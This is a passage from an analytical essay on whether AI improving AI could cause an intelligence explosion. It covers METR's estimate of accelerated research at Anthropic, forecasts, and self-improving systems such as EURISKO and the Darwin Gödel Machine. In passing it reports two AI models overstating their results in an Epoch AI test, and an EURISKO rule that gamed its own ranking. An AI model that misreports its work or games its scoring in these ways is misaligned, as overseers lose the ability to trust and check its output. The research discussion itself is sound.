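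A software intelligence explosion would also start with an enormous stock of chips. Companies would keep the benefits of scale they had already gained and miss only the benefits of further growth. AI researchers might look for methods that suited the chips they had, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. But they could still miss good ideas, because a method that works well mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and a company short of compute might never find out that it works.

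### Data and easily checked work

Training also needs data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit by training models on the models' own successful attempts. The same approach suits much of AI research, because an agent can change the training code, run it, and soon see whether the model learns faster. In biology, an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment with unclear results.

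It is uncertain how much past algorithmic progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most of it did. They expect better filtering of internet text to be a one-time gain, but think companies could keep producing practice tasks for post-training, with AI helping to design them. They also cite research that found most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

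If progress depends on quick, reliable checking, AI might accelerate in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which affect the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient, and use that skill to improve further, without becoming much better at running a business or treating patients.

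An acceleration in algorithmic efficiency would spread to broad capabilities only if efficiency gains kept improving them. If each doubling of efficiency did less for medical research than the one before, medical progress could stay steady or even slow while efficiency grew ever faster. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect faster progress in software, games, mathematics and related fields, perhaps with breakthroughs in computational chemistry, and slow progress in messier fields.

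The division might not last. A narrow system being optimized for a benchmark could, for instance, discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a *growth spurt*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

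The loop could slow if AI can't improve some part of the process. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two steps, and AI can improve only the first. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Because the second step always takes 50 units, overall efficiency can never quite double, however much AI improves the first.

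The loop could also slow because some algorithms have little room left to improve. The low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic might already use 50% of a chip's capacity, in which case they can improve by a factor of two at most. Other algorithms have improved by several factors of ten and may have much further to go. AI is likely to be most useful where results are easy to check, as with code that makes a finished model run faster. A new network design is harder to test, so AI may help less with the kind of change that brought the largest gains in the past.

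METR found a similar pattern in July 2026 when it had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. This was a single run on one small model. A more capable agent might get further before levelling off, so progress could come in spurts as models improve.

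### Chips, factories and revenue

An acceleration that stalled for lack of compute could resume if the supply of chips grew, and AI could help increase that supply. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two hardware loops alongside the software one. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. In the chip production loop, AI also takes over making chips and building the factories. If the software loop could not cause an explosion alone, it might do so together with the chip technology loop, or with both hardware loops.

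Chan and colleagues note that the hardware loops are much slower because manufacturing and construction take years. Even if new software needs a three-month training run, a hardware cycle of two or three years would take eight to twelve times as long. Building new factories causes the longest delays, and Forethought expects AI to automate that work last.

But the slower loops may be more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating without the others:

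| Loop | Main source of delay | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Manufacturing new designs | about 65% |
| Chip production | Building factories | about 80% |

These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense. Returns to chip research have been high, and building a second factory takes only the money, materials and labour to copy the first, with no new ideas needed. AI already assists with chip design, and better robots could help it take over production.

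Revenue provides another loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. This could speed up progress even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time for training efficiency at 4.5 months. The gap between the two rates could widen after full automation, because AI systems doing the research could speed up software much more easily than the construction of data centres.

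One company can expand quickly by outbidding others for existing chips, but the whole industry can't grow faster than its suppliers. Local opposition also slows growth, and in the United States it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how such loops reinforce each other. Research in one field can make research in other fields more productive, and higher output can pay for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, the growth rate goes to infinity within six years.

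They also found that tasks which resist automation need not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. Their result partly answers the argument for a tenfold limit, but it relies on hardware and the wider economy as well as software, so it doesn't show that a single company could do the same on the chips it already has.

The loop through the whole economy has barely begun. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If AI advances mainly in narrow capabilities, this loop will stay weak for longer, because most customers pay for broad ones.

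## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI already speeds up AI research measurably inside the leading AI companies. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to many of its internal records in the second half of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

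Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as many hours as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

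The main published evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score devised by Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, and METR compared how fast its models' scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
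| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two, whereas 1.1 times would be hardly any acceleration. The 95% interval excludes 1.1 because it allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval doesn't account for the choice of models, and that different assumptions about task difficulty produce the wider range. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

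METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

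Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of the evidence for that is missing too.

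Incentives may also have influenced what Anthropic and METR reported. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised the redactions. But Anthropic had been more cautious in public than it needed to be, given its private figures. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

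A doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic is therefore a credible estimate, made by people who saw far more than other outsiders did. The published scores alone support only a range of 1.1 to 3 times the earlier pace.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her inference has four stages:

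| What speeds up | Main assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | METR's estimate is right, and AI is the main cause | 2 |
| Software | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2 to 3 |
| Research labour, at first | Labour and experimental compute matter equally | 4 to 9 |
| Research labour, now | Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner | about 10 |

Better software and more training compute both improve AI capabilities, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra progress. Suppose that each used to supply half. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2, compute still supplies 0.5, so software's contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, or threefold. If software used to supply two-thirds, its contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra estimated a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up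 and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The third stage accounts for experiments. Cotra used the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and experimental compute, so four times as much labour only doubles the pace of software progress. Speeding up software progress two- to threefold then needs a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour.

The result of this stage depends heavily on the weights given to compute and labour. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight in their estimate for OpenAI, and with those weights Cotra's method would require 8 to 27 times as much labour. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead, about 3 to 5 times as much would be enough.

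If labour and compute are strong complements, no amount of extra labour could produce a 2.5-fold speed-up in software. With equal starting weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. METR's finding therefore counts against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, in which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The finding could still fit that estimate if Anthropic sped up the growth of its experimental compute, since METR's published statement covers only training compute. It could also fit if AI helped researchers choose better experiments, which would have a similar effect to adding chips.

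The last stage accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic hires people at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may have reached about tenfold after several months at that pace, although she says it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same idea to a reported fourfold gain. Its test was whether Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but its staff could work four hours in every hour, meetings included.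 The post judged a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely at the time.

Direct evidence on labour is weak. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack messaging system, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them in October. The average answer was about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Earlier estimates were much lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. METR gave tentative reasons to think even those answers were too high.

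Kwa (2026) estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, he calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain.

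### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic keeps adding staff and chips, so its doubled pace doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without those additions. In September, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether it would, measuring AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each one-point gain makes AI more useful for research but leaves harder problems for the next generation of models. They calculated that a one-point gain must raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. From the speed-ups that engineers reported, they estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came out.

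The 15% is, in effect, how much harder progress gets with each point. If productivity rose by only 9% per point, a company with a fixed staff and stock of chips would take 5 or 6% longer over each point than over the one before. After ten points, a point would take about 70% longer than it did at the start. If productivity rose by 20% per point instead, each point would take about 4% less time than the last.

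Cunningham and colleagues also found that the return had been increasing, so they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a report published seven weeks later, METR found both more help from AI and faster capability growth. The calculation divides one by the other, so these findings do not necessarily push the figure over the threshold.

A rough check suggests that Cotra's tenfold speed-up is compatible with a loop that could not yet sustain itself. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If research productivity rose tenfold in a year, starting from no AI help, the gain would be about 8% per point, or 9% with the staff's twelvefold figure. Reaching the 15% threshold for a self-sustaining loop would take an almost 60-fold rise. The check assumes that points on Anthropic's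 version of the index are the same size as Epoch AI's, and the 15% threshold is no firmer than the estimates of the returns to research behind it.

The futurist Ramez Naam drew on the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the figures of Cunningham and colleagues, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The gap between these estimates shows that the model's inputs are highly uncertain.

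Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. In a later example, Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing, according to Infobae, that daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level, while METR estimated that capabilities were improving only about twice as fast. Naam also argues that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace.

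Naam, writing in September, saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report weakens any claim that the pace has not changed, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his main argument, which is about whether the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next.

### What AI can do in the laboratory

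Estimates of the whole feedback loop depend on many assumptions. Tests of specific research tasks are easier to interpret, but each covers only a small part of the process.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate measures the amount of work, which may not reflect its importance, and relies on Claude models to judge Claude's contribution.

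Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is too small to explain a doubled pace. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the doubling would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Automation of programming is much further along. According to the securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In earlier internal tests at Anthropic, reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another of these tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures come from the company, and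 no one has audited them. Faster training code also speeds up research less if researchers spend most of their time deciding what to train.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests that kind of decision by giving a model eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model works with the same coding agent, so the test separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

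A laboratory whose researchers learn 2.3 times as much from each experiment benefits about as much as if it had 2.3 times as many chips. If the trend continued, AI could ease the shortage of chips for experiments, the bottleneck that worries sceptics most. But TasteVal doesn't test whether models can find promising problems, because they work on problems that someone else has chosen.

In a harder test, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports, so a company relying on them would need people or other systems to check the work. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their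 results don't measure how well they can invent new ones.

Epoch AI's test involved only one method, and models are improving quickly, but the kind of work it covers may matter more than its share of researchers' time suggests. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of a decade's efficiency gains to two innovations. AI that improved everything except such rare inventions could speed up research greatly until few ideas were left to refine.

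### A sudden improvement at OpenAI

A second company, OpenAI, published evidence of faster progress on 22 November. It reported the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the long training run before post-training, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, predict that progress will slow down instead.

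The figure of seven is partly a result of how little pretraining loss had improved before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in those years through post-training and longer reasoning, neither of which affects pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

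On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He gave the same warning, that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The data also don't show what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped with the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had worked out, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. Loss would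 drop steeply for a while and then return to roughly its old trend.

Ord raised another possibility, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small, and broader measures of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model could predict text much better without a matching gain in its test scores.

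OpenAI's data are good evidence that its pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. A backlog of human ideas would produce much the same chart as a new wave of AI-assisted research.

### Researchers and forecasters

AI researchers took the loop seriously before these measurements existed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets good at programming and then gradually takes over scientific work.

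They disagreed about what would come next, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company staff know more about what their systems can do, but they may also be more likely to believe in the project they chose to join. Either could explain the split, and the sample can't show which. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through personal contacts, and held the interviews in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

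Seventeen participants expected companies to keep more of their strongest research systems for internal use. That prediction already looks sound, because METR's estimate for Anthropic depends partly on models the company had not released.

METR's report changed some forecasts dramatically. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had barely changed by August. By 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given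 it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

The AI Futures Project reasoned that if AI causes 80% of a twofold acceleration, then AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. By that estimate, Anthropic was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion.

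The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The writer Benjamin Todd reached a forecast similar to the AI Futures Project's by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation figures. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

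These forecasts are less independent than they look, because both used evidence from Anthropic. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's estimate, and Todd relied mainly on Anthropic's ratings. If something other than AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, the case for 2027 loses much of its support.

### A jump, a faster pace or compounding

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, proposes reasoning training as such a cause. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. No one credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too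 weak.

This explanation fits the public scores well, and it could help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It fits less well with METR's view that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but the reasons for that view are redacted.

What happens after AI progress speeds up depends on the cause. A new method or an unusually large model might bring a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. A lasting improvement in training, or a fixed amount of help from AI, would raise the pace to a new steady level. If gains in capability compound, with each one speeding up the search for the next, the pace would keep rising.

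All three could have produced the same total gain by now. Suppose that Anthropic's scores used to rise by about 15 points a year and then rose by 29 in the year to October 2026. If compounding means that the pace doubles every year, the total gains since October 2025 would be:

| Pattern | By October 2026 | By April 2027 | By October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 29 | 37 | 44 |
| Steady faster pace | 29 | 44 | 58 |
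| Compounding | 29 | 53 | 87 |

The evidence is strongest against the explanation that Mythos was a single large jump and the pace of progress did not change. The public models' scores alone could fit this explanation, but the scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. There may have been both a jump and a change in pace. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the scores after it still rose 1.63 times as fast as before, and this fit matched the data quite well.

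We can't tell from one year of scores whether progress is compounding or just moving at a steady, faster pace. The rapid improvement in TasteVal and the rise in Claude's share of research both suggest that AI's help is still growing. Cotra thinks it's natural to expect more capable models to speed up researchers more and more, and naively extrapolating that trend gives superintelligence within a year. But for progress to compound without more people and chips, AI's help has to grow faster than the problems get harder, and the estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% suggests that it doesn't yet. Progress could still compound for a while as companies add more of both.

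By October 2027, the index scores projected from a steady pace and from this version of compounding would differ by 29 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The index may be a poor guide by then, because Anthropic's models are approaching full marks on many of the benchmarks used to calculate it.

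## Programs that improve themselves

Anthropic's doubled pace depends on thousands of people and a growing stock of chips. Good's idea, in its most literal form, requires only a single program that rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it. Researchers have been trying to build such a program for more than forty years.

### What makes self-improvement recursive

Yudkowsky called such a program a *seed AI*. It could start out less capable than its designers, as long as it could understand and improve its own design. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits him with the requirement that the program get better at improving itself, not only at performing tasks. A chess program that rewrote itself to play better chess would not meet this requirement, because skill at chess doesn't help with editing code.

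Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more passes nothing would change. The total gain would be about 24%. The gains stop because each pass makes the compiler run faster without adding new optimisations, and it has already applied the ones it has.

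Yampolskiy's definition of recursive improvement would include inventing a faster kind of memory, but not buying more memory. In 2015 he knew of no working software that met the definition.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to building a self-improving program in the early years. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any interesting idea. AM rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped finding much that was new, because the rules that suited the simple ideas it started with worked badly on the newer ones.

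EURISKO, its successor, could also change its rules. It stored them in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could modify another rule or itself. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat used it to design fleets for a national tournament of the war game Traveller, and won both times. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO 40%, because he had regularly checked its results and thrown out the bad ones.

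EURISKO did not set off runaway progress. Most changes to a rule made it worse or meaningless, and some apparent improvements were spurious. One rule rose in the program's rankings by adding its own name to the list of contributors to other rules' discoveries. Lenat came to believe that the program lacked the background knowledge to tell which changes made sense, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

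### Improvement by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced in *Goedel Machines* (2003), guards against bad changes by requiring a proof before each one. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, hardware and surroundings, and a utility function that values possible outcomes. One part of the program does ordinary work while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

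The last condition matters because a small gain now might prevent a larger one later. A valid proof rules that out, provided the machine's starting assumptions are true. The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. Earlier designs, such as Levin's universal search, which systematically tries possible programs, had a top-level procedure that could never change.

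Nobody has made the Gödel machine practical. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that it had still not been built, and proposed judging changes by their observed effects to avoid proof searches that require a lot of computation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why proof is a poor fit for modern AI. A tool for running tests might confuse an AI programmer whose model learned to work with a different one, even though the tool looks obviously useful. To prove that it wouldn't, someone would have to derive the behaviour of a huge neural network from axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

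### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model never changes, and the agent can edit only its scaffold. The program keeps every working version in an archive and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate model read the record of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
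3. Let the parent make that change to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. Store the child and its score if it can still edit code, and discard it otherwise.

The choice of parent is random, with weights that favour high scores and few working children:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

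An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only 20% but has no children yet gets almost the same weight, 0.047. So the search keeps selecting weaker agents, in case one of them leads to a better one. This helped in the main run, where the line of descent to the best agent included two agents that did worse than their parents.

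That run produced 80 children. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. They had also learned to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

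Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

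The fourth row is the most important to the question of an intelligence explosion because it shows a version without recursion, in which the agents improve but the editor doesn't. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so recursion added roughly ten points on each.

Even that may be too high an estimate, because the full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed editor or no archive made the same number of attempts for about $10,000 each. But gains with the fixed editor tapered off early, so more money might not have helped it much. About 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing. This suggests that the agents did get better at changing themselves, although keeping the ability to edit code is a weak test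 of improvement.

### Improving other programs

Other systems apply the same kind of search to useful software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to write variations of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes this combination as evolutionary search. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do an important calculation in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

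Because Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, this was a self-improvement loop, but a very weak one. If every generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. A shorter training run also doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding improvements.

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised a simpler loop called *autoresearch*. An agent repeatedly proposes a change to the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the change if the result improves. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) points out that the loop improves the code for one problem but leaves the agent itself unchanged.

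The agent may even get worse at choosing what to try. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff": as an autoresearch loop accumulates successes, its judgement becomes more committed and less reliable. One remedy is to improve the search itself. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), a second loop uses the same model to write new search methods for the first. On Karpathy's benchmark, this produced five times the improvement of the ordinary loop, though the second loop also used extra computation and time. The second loop did not improve itself, so the process could not continue past this one step.

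### The successors of 2025 and 2026

Several projects have made the Darwin Gödel Machine's search more efficient. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges a potential parent by the success of all its descendants, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. Changing only the scaffold raised a fairly small open-weight model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the finished scaffold.

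In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the benchmark from the loop. Their system, ELITE, makes several changes to the same parent, reads the resulting code, and combines the changes that fit together. It runs basic checks to confirm that the new program works, but doesn't use task scores to choose the changes. On 60 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as the former and 3.2 times as fast as the latter.

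These projects show that search can get cheaper. Two others tested whether the improver itself gets better, which is what a seed AI needs.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the code that does a task and the code that makes improvements into one program, and let the program edit both. They ran it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved improvers and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent for an unfamiliar task: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with zero for those built by the original improver.

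Most of the benefit came from the improver. Transferring it without the evolved task code gave a gain of 62 points, while transferring only the task code gave 10. This is good evidence that a program can learn general methods of improvement. The evolved improvers had, for example, started recording which changes worked and noting what to try next.

The starting agent, however, scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. In a longer test of 200 attempts, in which the improver could also keep changing, the evolved improver reached 64% and a fresh one 61%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The evolved improver had a head start, but there was little sign that its advantage grew. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

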